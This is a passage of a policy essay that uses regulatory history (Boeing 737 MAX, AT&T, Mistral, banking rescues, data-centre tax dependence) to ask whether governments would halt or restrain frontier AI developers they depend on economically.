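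The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, after Boeing employees had done most of the certification work. American law lets the FAA delegate such work to a manufacturer's employees, who are supposed to represent the agency while they do it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to supervise about 1,500 Boeing representatives. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure".

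Delegation made it easier for Boeing to control what the FAA knew. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. In 2016 the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who approved the removal did not know that Boeing had just redesigned the software to give it more power over the aircraft.

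In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a change to MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years. The FAA still let the aircraft fly. It relied on a reminder to pilots about emergency procedures while Boeing prepared a software fix, which the agency expected by July 2019.

A rough calculation suggests why officials might have thought that reasonable. The forecast was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If risk rises in proportion to the number flying, the chance of a crash among the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have been about 2% during the seven months before the fix. But the analysts had assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If 10 in 100 failed, the chance would have been about 21%. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10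 seconds to respond, when FAA guidance assumed four, and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it could keep flying. Fortune (2019) reported that American regulators reiterated their support after the European Union had banned the aircraft, and that Boeing's chief executive defended it in a call with President Trump. On 12 March the acting head of the FAA said that there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing representatives showed FAA officials data on the similarities between the two flights, along with physical evidence from the crash site. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon, and much of the information that changed its position came from Boeing.

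China's decision to ground the Boeing 737 MAX was unusual because its regulator normally followed the FAA, according to Oman Observer's *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout*. Chinese airlines had 97 of the planes, more than any other country's, according to Goh, reporting for Reuters, so grounding them was expensive. But Boeing was not a Chinese company, and its troubles could help China in its trade talks with Washington, although analysts thought China would have had to act anyway. European regulators had no national stake in Boeing either, and Airbus, its main competitor, is European. Foreign authorities may have acted faster because they were more cautious, or because grounding the plane hurt another country's champion.

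The five months between the two MAX crashes mattered more than the two days between the Chinese and American groundings. The two-day gap attracts the most attention, though no MAX crashed during it. In the five months, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, and the FAA had itself forecast further crashes.

### The break-up of AT&T

The American telephone company AT&T was at least as important to its government as Boeing. It provided most of the country's local and long-distance service, and the armed forces depended on its network. It also made its own equipment through a subsidiary, Western Electric, which the Justice Department sued to separate from AT&T in 1949. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, later sent the attorney general a letter, written by AT&T, arguing that the separation would endanger defense projects and harm the nation. The case ended in 1956 without a break-up.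 According to the Federal Judicial Center, the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, had also told the department that it saw no need for one.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the Defense Department objected again. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the administration to drop the case, arguing that national security required a single network. His department also analysed how a break-up would affect defence, and AT&T wanted to use the analysis as evidence. According to an opinion in the case, published by vLex, the court had to consider whether AT&T had written or co-written the analysis.

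This time the objection failed. The government and AT&T announced a settlement on 8 January 1982, and AT&T gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional ones, on 1 January 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT and T Divestiture*.

One difference was who made the decision. William Baxter, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had two superiors who might have yielded to the Pentagon, but both had withdrawn from the case because of conflicts of interest. History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement* describes how this made Baxter the department's chief official on the case, reporting to the White House. He chose to run it personally. His job was to protect competition, and he was not responsible for maintaining the telephone network.

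The court also made delay harder. Judge Harold Greene set a trial date of 15 January 1981 and gave the incoming Reagan administration only a short time to negotiate, according to EBSCO. In September he refused to dismiss the case. AT&T, which had settled without a trial in 1956, then had to weigh a settlement against the risk of a judgment. Its chairman, Charles Brown, later called the break-up the "least worst" of his alternatives (Baxter, Brown and colleagues, *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*).

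By the 1970s the government also had a reason to think that protecting AT&T would hold the country back. Bruce Owen, a former Justice Department economist quoted in a collection from the Congressional Research Service (1984), said the industry was adopting new technology more slowly than a competitive one would. AT&T had small rivals by then, and had asked Congress for a law that would have put them out of business. These rivals showed that other companies could provide at least part of the service. Wirecard had no such rival in the DAX, and Boeing was the only American maker of large passenger jets.

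The remedy also mattered, because the break-up changed who owned the telephone network without shutting it down. The Pentagon's fears had some basis, since officials afterwards had to find new ways to coordinate emergency communications among separate companies. The case is good evidence that a government can restrain a single champion over military objections. It is much weaker evidence about action across all frontier AI developers, which would slow the capability that the government values.

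### The cases that people remember

Wirecard and the 737 MAX are famous because protection ended in disaster. If BaFin had banned short-selling to protect an honest company from false allegations, the share price would have recovered and parliament would have held no inquiry. Nobody counts such cases, so these two show how protection can go wrong but not how often it does.

Hindsight adds to the problem, though ESMA's reviewers tried to disregard what they had learned since the collapse. A regulator in early 2019 had to weigh a newspaper's reports, which could have been wrong, against years of audited accounts.

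Cases in which a regulator acted promptly against a champion are also easy to forget. In January 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner, after battery failures that had killed nobody. The FAA had delegated work to Boeing on that aircraft too. Boeing's status as a champion did not prevent action, but two batteries had failed within two weeks, so officials could see the danger without a forecast, and the cost of grounding was modest because only about 50 Dreamliners were in service.

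### France and Mistral

Mistral, a French AI developer, was only a few months old when the French government began to defend it in Brussels. During negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding obligations for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and that the law regulate uses of AI instead of the models. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to consider.

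Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, argued publicly that the draft law could kill the company. President Emmanuel Macron warned in December that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

France was trying to make sure that its champion would never face a rule. This was different from forbearance, in which a regulator chooses not to enforce an existing rule against a firm that it knows or suspects is breaking it. France also had a respectable argument for its policy, which was that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Mistral's models were well behind the best American ones, so a French official could reasonably have thought that Mistral's posed almost no danger. But the argument about uses applied equally to American models, and France pressed it hardest after it had a developer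 to protect.

France won some concessions but not everything it wanted. The December 2023 agreement placed obligations on all developers of general-purpose models, with lighter obligations for many open models and stricter ones for the most capable models. It presumed a model was in the stricter group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, far more than Mistral's released models had needed. The European Parliament and most member states had no frontier developer to defend, so France had to bargain with others who valued Mistral less. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. Some members of the European Parliament then asked whether they had weakened the law for the sake of European independence or for an American company's partner.

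When a country has only one leading developer, acting against that company is almost the same as acting against the country's whole frontier AI industry. Any serious restriction on Mistral would have restricted the whole French effort. The United States has several leading developers, so it can more easily be harsh with one. Wang and Gewirtz observe that the US and Chinese governments are both still trying to decide whether their AI companies are national champions or threats to national security. A government can also stop favouring a company, as China did with Alibaba.

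### The White House and the British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The institute, which Britain set up in 2023, tests leading developers' models before release under voluntary arrangements. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

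A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared the models with partners. This is a plausible reason for a short delay, because a model that finds weaknesses in software could expose American networks. The official also gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies". That is a claim about who should examine a company first, and it would apply even to a model that posed no danger to American networks.

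The government wanted to test the models itself, so its request did not shield the companies from scrutiny as BaFin shielded Wirecard. If the British testers receive the models soon afterwards, they lose little except time. But a long delay would remove a check that worked in the Boeing case, where foreign regulators could ground the 737 MAX without the FAA's agreement because the aircraft flew in their airspace. The British institute can test a model only if someone provides it. Without access, there would be one fewer outside body to catch a danger that an American agency overlooked.

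## Growth, tax revenue and public shareholdings

Governments chose to treat Wirecard and Mistral as national champions. A company can also gain protection without any minister deciding to give it, because the country's growth, jobs and tax revenue depend on its spending. The decision rule represents this as E, the economic cost of acting. When the economy depends on a business's investment, the business has what political scientists call structural power, whether or not it lobbies.

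### Why a company may not need to ask for leniency

The idea comes mainly from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he observed that a market economy leaves decisions about factories, technology and hiring to private companies. A government needs those decisions to go well but cannot order companies to invest, so it has to offer them incentives. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books contrasts this with the view, common among liberal political scientists, that business was one interest group among many, like unions and churches.

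Lindblom described the mechanism in a 1982 essay, "The Market as Prison". A government proposes a rule that would reduce profits, and some companies postpone projects that no longer look worthwhile. People lose their jobs, and voters blame the officials in power. Officials who foresee this abandon the rule before anyone has threatened them. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the argument to the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory.

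An official considering whether to halt frontier AI training could reason the same way, expecting this to cause cancelled data centres and falling share prices before the next election. Such reasoning is hard to document because it requires no meeting or donation, and the official may never write it down. This also weakens the theory, since almost any case of inaction seems to fit it.

### When the threat is weak

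Business often loses political fights, which suggests that officials do not always give way in advance. Pepper Culpepper's *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) considers why, and concludes that governments and companies depend on each other. Governments need investment, while companies need access to markets that governments regulate. The balance varies by company and by state. Culpepper's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016) gives the example of the largest banks in the American market, which earn most of their money there and so have a lot to lose from offending American authorities.

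A company has the most bargaining power with a government when it can easily invest elsewhere and no other company would replace it. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that American business lost some of its power in the 1930s, when social policy moved from the states to the federal government. A company could leave a state that taxed it heavily, but leaving the country was much harder.

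Frontier AI developers would also find it hard to leave the United States. Their data centres cannot move, and the government controls exports of the chips they would need abroad. But investors can still hurt the economy by declining to fund new data centres. Halting all frontier development would remove the reason for much of this construction, so it would be expensive even if no company could leave. If the government stopped only one developer, competitors could take over its chips and customers, and most of the investment would continue.

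*Structural Power without the Structure* criticises Culpepper and other recent writers from a class-centred position. If structural power does belong to investors as a group, it should protect the AI industry much better than it protects any one company in it.

In a 1988 model, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed that a government can redistribute income away from shareholders without reducing investment if it designs its policies well, but that companies invest less while they are expecting those policies. If something similar holds for AI, a long debate about a halt could slow growth even if the government never imposed one, although developers might instead rush to build before any limit took effect.

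### How much growth depends on AI

In 2025 the United States spent about $425 billion on building data centres, nearly 1.5% of GDP, according to City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute. AI accounted for a much larger share of growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 39% of growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment.

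The two estimates cover different periods and different kinds of spending, and growth was unusually slow in the first half of the year, so any one contribution looks large. Both also overstate what the country would have lost without AI. American companies import much of their computing equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. Furman himself thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that the resulting growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference.

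Data-centre construction can also keep supplying a high share of growth only if spending on it keeps rising. If spending stayed at $425 billion for another year, it would add nothing to growth, even though builders and electricians would still have work. If it fell by half, it would subtract about 0.7 percentage points from growth, or about half that if half the spending went on imports. A loss of that size could turn a slow year into a recession. It would be far smaller than the damage from the catastrophes that a halt is meant to prevent, but it would come sooner, and officials could be much surer of it.

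Many people with no other connection to AI are exposed to it through the stock market. In late 2025 seven technology companies, most of them large investors in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Many workers keep their retirement savings in funds that track the index. If those seven companies lost 30% of their value and the others lost nothing, a saver with $100,000 in such a fund would lose about $10,000. Public pension funds own shares too, and when their returns fall short, state and local governments have to contribute more. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as large as the one that began in 2000 would destroy about $20 trillion of American household wealth.

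These figures measure the cost of a general collapse. Halting one company's training would cost much less, unless investors took it as a sign that the government would soon stop the others.

### How AI companies produce tax revenue

A developer that loses money owes no federal corporate income tax, and it can deduct most of its losses from profits in later years. But its employees and the people who build its data centres pay tax on their wages, and its investors pay tax when they sell shares at a gain. According to an opinion article in Deseret News, individual income tax provides more than half of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 11%.

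The same article points out that AI companies sell their products as a replacement for labour, which provides most of the government's tax revenue. A treasury might therefore gain revenue from the construction of AI systems but lose it once they are in use. Amodei, among others, has proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which would raise money as AI did more of the work. This would help replace the lost revenue but also make the government more dependent on AI companies.

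California is especially exposed because it taxes capital gains as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%, and because many shareholders in AI companies live there. In November 2025 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, said enthusiasm for AI had raised income tax revenue. It also warned that the stock market might be overheated, and it forecast a deficit of about $18 billion despite the extra revenue. If a fall in share prices reduced taxable gains by $100 billion, the state would lose $10 billion at an average tax rate of 10%.

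Such revenue can fall quickly, as it did in California. In May 2022 the governor announced a surplus of nearly $100 billion. Share prices then fell. The state had let taxpayers file late, and it had already budgeted for the income when it discovered that receipts would be about $26 billion short. By December 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office was forecasting a deficit of $68 billion.

### Loudoun County's data centres

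Loudoun County, a suburb of Washington with about 440,000 residents, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Its dependence on them is easier to measure than a whole country's. Data centres paid the county $733 million in property taxes in 2024, a third of its total, according to a leaflet posted by the Minnesota House of Representatives that cites Virginia's legislative auditors. For the fiscal year ending in June 2027, the county expects $417 million from taxes on the buildings and $879 million from taxes on the equipment inside them. City Journal puts the combined figure at 45% of nearly $2.9 billion in county tax revenue.

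To replace all of that expected revenue, Loudoun would have to collect about 80% more from everyone else. Residents would notice, because the county cut homeowners' property tax rate every year for a decade. Data centres also need few public services. County officials estimate that the centres bring in about $26 in tax for every $1 spent on serving them, Columbia Gorge News reports.

The expected revenue is less certain than property tax revenue usually is. Computers lose value quickly, so the county depends on owners continuing to install new ones. It overestimated its revenue one year because electricity grid problems delayed upgrades, then collected far more than forecast the next, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. A halt to frontier AI could therefore reduce Loudoun's revenue even if no data centres closed. The loss would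 be far less than 45%, though, because many of the county's data centres run websites and ordinary business software.

Officials have tried to limit the county's dependence on data-centre revenue. Since 2023 they have put tens of millions of dollars a year into a fund to cushion falls in that revenue. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), slides from a local group, describes a plan to stop the dependence from rising, partly by using surplus data-centre taxes to avoid new debt. This is hard because data centres supplied 69% of the latest increase in local taxes. In October, Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reported that the county already had to prepare for the money to slow down.

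### When residents and legislators push back

Although data centres bring Loudoun revenue, in March 2025 its elected board ended the rule that had let companies build them in certain areas without public review. Residents had complained about noise, ugly buildings and data centres close to their homes. *Data center backlash heats up* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the opposition has also affected the positions politicians take in the midterm elections.

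The board restricted future construction but allowed projects already under way to continue. Loudoun still issued permits for more than 10 million square feet of data-centre space in 2025, as Cann (2026) reports in *'We've been screwed'*. Giving up possible future revenue is much easier than cutting a service the county already pays for. For the same reason, a national government would find it easier to limit the next generation of AI models than to withdraw models that companies and public offices already use.

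Nearby Prince William County raised taxes on data-centre owners without driving them away. In 2024 it increased the tax rate on their equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of value, and its revenue from data centres rose by 77% that year, to $293.7 million, according to Prince William County (2025). The county later raised the rate to $4.15 and, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, approved $4.50 for fiscal year 2027, which is higher than Loudoun's rate. Demand for data centres was booming, so the result may not hold in a weaker market.

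At the state level, legislators compromised. Virginia's Senate wanted to repeal a sales tax exemption for data centres and reclaim $1.9 billion. Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's head of economic development, argued in SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia* that the industry had invested more than $200 billion in reliance on the exemption and that the state should keep its word. Legislators kept the exemption but taxed data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. They also agreed to return anything collected above $600 million a year, according to Virginia Business. The tax reaches that limit at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would not discourage growth beyond that point.

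All these governments wanted data centres to keep running and paying taxes. Their willingness to tax and restrict the industry shows that its structural power has limits, but it is weak evidence about whether they would support a halt, which would reduce their tax revenue.

### When the government owns shares

In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of Intel, the American chipmaker, for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel in grants. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote as the board recommended, with limited exceptions. Earlier that month President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. After the deal he wrote that he would help companies that made such agreements and that he loved to see their share prices rise.

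In June 2026 the US government was considering taking stakes in AI developers, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, a federal programme of investment accounts for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) reports that they had not decided by the middle of the month. Trump argued that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026).

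In early July, Altman suggested that every leading AI company give 5% of its shares to American public funds, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS (2026) in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. By then, the talks had produced proposals but no purchase of shares.

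Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, that gave the public half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which describes the threshold, also reported that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders presented this as a way for the public to slow AI down.

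The bill would also give the public a reason to object to a slowdown. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. If strict safety rules reduced the companies' value by 40%, the fund would lose $2.8 trillion and the payment would fall to about $600. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would lose only $20 billion from the same fall, a small sum for the federal government.

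| Public holding | Status | State's share of a fall in value | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel "golden share" | In force since June 2025 | Almost none | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions |
| Intel | Acquired in August 2025 | About a tenth | Almost none |
| Altman's idea for leading AI developers | Suggested in July 2026 | A twentieth | Would depend on the terms |
| Sanders's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Half | Votes and board influence through a commission |

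Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, warns in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI developer may hesitate to intervene over safety or competition. Abdullahi (2026) raises the same conflict of interest in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. The economist Alfred Kahn saw a similar problem in regulators that own no shares. In a 1971 passage quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. A government that taxes profits already gains when companies do well, so buying shares strengthens an existing interest.

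A shareholder, however, may learn about a company's plans and problems long before a regulator does. The FAA depended on Boeing for information about MCAS, whereas a government representative on an AI developer's board could ask for test results directly. Ownership can also bring control. The R Street Institute, which opposes public stakes because they give politicians too much power, reports that the Trump administration used its special share in US Steel to prevent the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. But the administration used that control to keep production going, and a government that owns shares in an AI developer might be just as reluctant to halt the developer's work.

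China has used small shareholdings to gain influence without much financial risk. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and a seat on the subsidiary's board. The state's plans for DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, appear more ambitious. In June 2026 the national AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), was reportedly finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Zhang thinks the state wants not only to support a national champion but also to coordinate DeepSeek's work with the rest of the Chinese industry, for example by having it design models for Huawei's chips. If she is right, the state may readily give DeepSeek orders, but stopping the company would also set back the chipmakers that the state is trying to build up.

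The government's incentives also depend on how many companies it invests in. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would have a reason to spare OpenAI and perhaps to be harder on its competitors. Under Altman's suggestion, it would own part of every leading developer, so stopping one would cost it little if customers moved to the others. Halting frontier development at all of them would reduce the value of all its AI shares.

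## Too big to fail: what banking shows

Governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to close a dangerous company that the economy depended on, most often a bank. Closing a large bank may bring down others that lent to it, so the regulator has a reason to let it stay open. The bank and its creditors know this in advance.

### Why the threat fails

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, the defences are worth their cost, so the government pays for them. People who expect this ignore the announcement. Economists use the term time inconsistency for this problem, in which a threat that was worth making in advance is no longer worth carrying out when the time comes.

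Suppose a bank borrows 100 from depositors, who require no interest. It can make safe loans, which always repay 103, or risky loans, which repay 108 nine times in ten and 50 the tenth time. The risky loans repay 102.2 on average, so they are worse for the country.

If the risky loans fail, the bank has 50 and owes at least 100. Closing it would cost the economy 200, because the depositors' losses would bring down other banks. Covering the shortfall would cost 50, so the regulator pays, whatever it said beforehand.

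The bank's choice of loans depends on whether depositors expect a rescue. Depositors who expected closure, and could see that the loans were risky, would demand a promised repayment of about 105.6 to make up for the times they lost half their money. The bank's owners would then earn an average of 2.2 from risky loans and 3 from safe ones, so they would choose the safe ones. Depositors who expect a rescue ask for only 100. The owners then have a nine-in-ten chance of keeping 8 from risky loans, an average of 7.2, so they choose the risky ones. This is 5 more than risky loans would earn them if depositors expected closure, and the public pays that 5, on average, for rescues.

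The owners get nothing when the loans fail, even if the regulator rescues the bank. They gain because depositors no longer demand higher interest for the risk. Wiping out shareholders in a rescue therefore does not remove the incentive.

Depositors also do not need to be sure of a rescue. If they put its probability at r, and a rescue would return the 100 they lent, the owners' average profit from risky loans is 2.2 + 5r, which exceeds 3 once r is above 16%. So a regulator that rules out rescues has to convince depositors almost completely.

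### Continental Illinois

In early 1984 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, was trying to convince large depositors that they could lose money if their bank failed. Its insurance covered only the first $100,000 of a deposit, and its chairman, William Isaac, had told larger depositors to stop counting on a bailout, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Avoid Another Banking Crisis*. When Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank, failed in 1982, large depositors took significant losses. The FDIC then began a pilot programme that paid uninsured creditors of failed banks only the share it expected to recover. *Continental Illinois and “Too Big to Fail”*, a chapter of the FDIC's own history, says the agency hoped to extend this treatment to banks of every size.

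Continental Illinois, based in Chicago, was the country's seventh-largest bank. Its lending to businesses had grown from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, and it had bought $1 billion of Penn Square's speculative oil and gas loans. Illinois law prevented it from opening branches, so it had few ordinary savers and borrowed mostly from other banks and large investors. Insured deposits made up only about 15% of its liabilities.

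These lenders began to withdraw their money around 7 May 1984, and within ten days Continental had lost about 30% of its funding, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. On 17 May the FDIC announced that it would guarantee all the bank's creditors, however large, which effectively ended the pilot programme. The agency later took an 80% stake in the bank's parent company. The shareholders lost their investment and the managers lost their jobs. The FDIC put its final loss at about $1.1 billion.

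Officials relented because at least 180 other banks had substantial exposures to Continental, and because they feared that two more large banks might come under pressure. They may have been too pessimistic, since later studies of other banks' share prices found mixed and generally weak evidence that investors had expected the trouble to spread. But officials had only days to decide, and they would have been blamed far more for a collapse than for an unnecessary guarantee.

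Continental is an example of a regulator abandoning its threat. It is poor evidence that the bank took risks because it expected a rescue, since lenders who felt sure of a rescue would have had no reason to withdraw their money.

### The value of protection

The rescue changed what investors could expect. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, Todd Conover, whose office supervised national banks, defended it before Congress. According to the R Street Institute, The Wall Street Journal reported that he said the government would not currently allow any of the 11 largest banks to fail. At the same hearings, Congressman Stewart McKinney said there was now a new kind of bank, "too big to fail", and the phrase caught on.

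O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, used the announcement as a natural experiment, comparing how bank shares moved around that date with how they would otherwise have expected them to move. Shares in the protected banks gained value and shares in other banks lost it, by amounts that depended on each bank's size and solvency. Investors responded to the policy as the newspaper described it, so a regulator may create an expectation of rescue without meaning to.

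Later studies differ on how much protection is worth. Brewer and Jagtiani (2011), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail*, studied mergers between 1991 and 2004 and estimated that banks paid at least $15 billion extra for eight deals that took them past $100 billion in assets, a size that many people regarded as safe from failure. But a high price may reflect a manager's ambition as much as an expected subsidy. According to the CAIA Association, a professional body for investment managers, Bernadette Minton, René Stulz and Alvaro Taboada found that larger banks had lower valuations from 1987 to 2006, and that banks did not gain from crossing such thresholds.

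Protection is also worth less when the government may not be able to afford it. *Are Banks Too Big to Fail or Too Big to Save?* found that in 2008 the largest banks lost market value in countries with large budget deficits.

### Waiting in the hope of recovery

Officials can also avoid closing a bank by pretending that it is sound, which is a form of forbearance. American regulators did this on a large scale with savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages for up to 30 years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, the associations had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers, and many became insolvent.

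Regulators lowered the minimum capital for savings and loan associations from 5% of liabilities to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982, and relaxed the accounting rules. One practical reason was that the industry's insurance fund could not afford to close the insolvent associations. In 1983 closing them would have cost an estimated $25 billion, and the fund had about $6 billion.

The owners of an insolvent savings and loan association that stays open have little to lose by making a risky loan, because they recover their business if the loan succeeds and the insurer pays if it fails. Many associations attracted new deposits with high interest rates and put the money into speculative property. Between 1986 and 1995, more than 1,000 associations failed. The final cost was about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

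Forbearance caused only part of that increase. Property prices fell in several regions, Congress removed tax breaks for property investors, and some owners committed fraud. Waiting also let some associations recover when interest rates came down. But regulators could not reliably tell these from the hopeless ones, and the policy let both kinds keep growing.

Politicians have their own reasons to postpone closing a bank. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets over seven years in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or revoke its licence before an election than after one. Brown and Dinç allowed for the state of the economy and of each bank, and for lasting differences between countries. They also checked that elections called early did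 not explain the result. A bank's losses do not depend on when elections are held, so the delay is good evidence of political motives.

Their second study, *Too Many to Fail?* (2011), found that governments were also less likely to close a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak. This is the closest banking parallel to government action across all frontier AI developers. Healthy banks can take over the customers of a single failed bank, but if most banks are in trouble, closing them would leave many customers without a bank.

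### HSBC and the prosecutors

The banks in those studies were short of money. HSBC, a British bank, was highly profitable when it admitted in December 2012 that it had failed to guard against money laundering and had broken American sanctions. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through its American business. The Justice Department filed charges but agreed to drop them after five years if the bank reformed. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion, roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit that year.

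If convicted, HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States. George Osborne, the British finance minister, had written to American officials about the danger to financial stability. This argument also served his government's interest in protecting a national champion. In 2016 Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that senior Justice Department officials had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute.

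In March 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Two months later, he said that people had misconstrued the remark and that no bank was too big to prosecute.

Prosecutors were worried by the precedent of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after they charged it in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. But in 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States and stayed open, because the officials who controlled their licences chose not to revoke them. The government therefore had partial control over whether the disaster that prosecutors feared in 2012 would happen.

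### Rescuing a company and refusing to stop it

People who call an AI developer too big to fail may mean that the government would rescue it if it ran out of money, or that the government would not stop it if its models were dangerous. Banking provides evidence for both claims, but either could be true without the other.

| Case | Did the government rescue it? | Did officials hold back from restraining it? |
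|---|---|---|
| Insolvent savings and loans, 1980s | Repaid insured depositors | Yes, for years |
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Protected creditors but not shareholders | Supervisors underestimated its risks |
| HSBC, 2012 | No rescue needed | Yes, over a criminal conviction |
| Wirecard, 2020 | No | Yes, until €1.9 billion proved missing |

A rescue can increase the government's control. The FDIC was able to replace Continental's management because the bank could not survive without its money. *Managing the Crisis*, the agency's account of the period, notes that regulators closed most of the institutions considered too big to fail, while protecting depositors and other creditors. If an AI developer needed public money to survive, officials could demand almost any safety condition in return, but the government would then own an asset it might not want to damage.

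Rescuing a company also requires someone to spend public money and defend the decision, whereas leaving it alone requires no action. A government might therefore sincerely refuse to bail out an AI developer and still be unwilling to stop it.

Time inconsistency affects closing a bank differently from stopping an AI model. Once a bank's loans have failed, closing the bank does not recover the money and mainly serves to warn other banks. Stopping a dangerous AI model prevents harm that has not happened yet, so a regulator that believes in the danger has a much stronger reason to carry out its threat. But the regulator can only estimate the probability of an AI disaster, whereas it can see a bank's losses.

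### How AI developers depend on one another

The strongest reason to compare AI developers with banks is how much other companies could lose if a developer fails. Anthropic had to disclose its obligations when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that an early version of the filing listed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing, and that $213.8 billion of the total was conditional or could end early. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year from the end of September 2026 and expects about half of the total to fall due by the end of 2030. Some contracts may require Anthropic to pay for computing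 it does not use.

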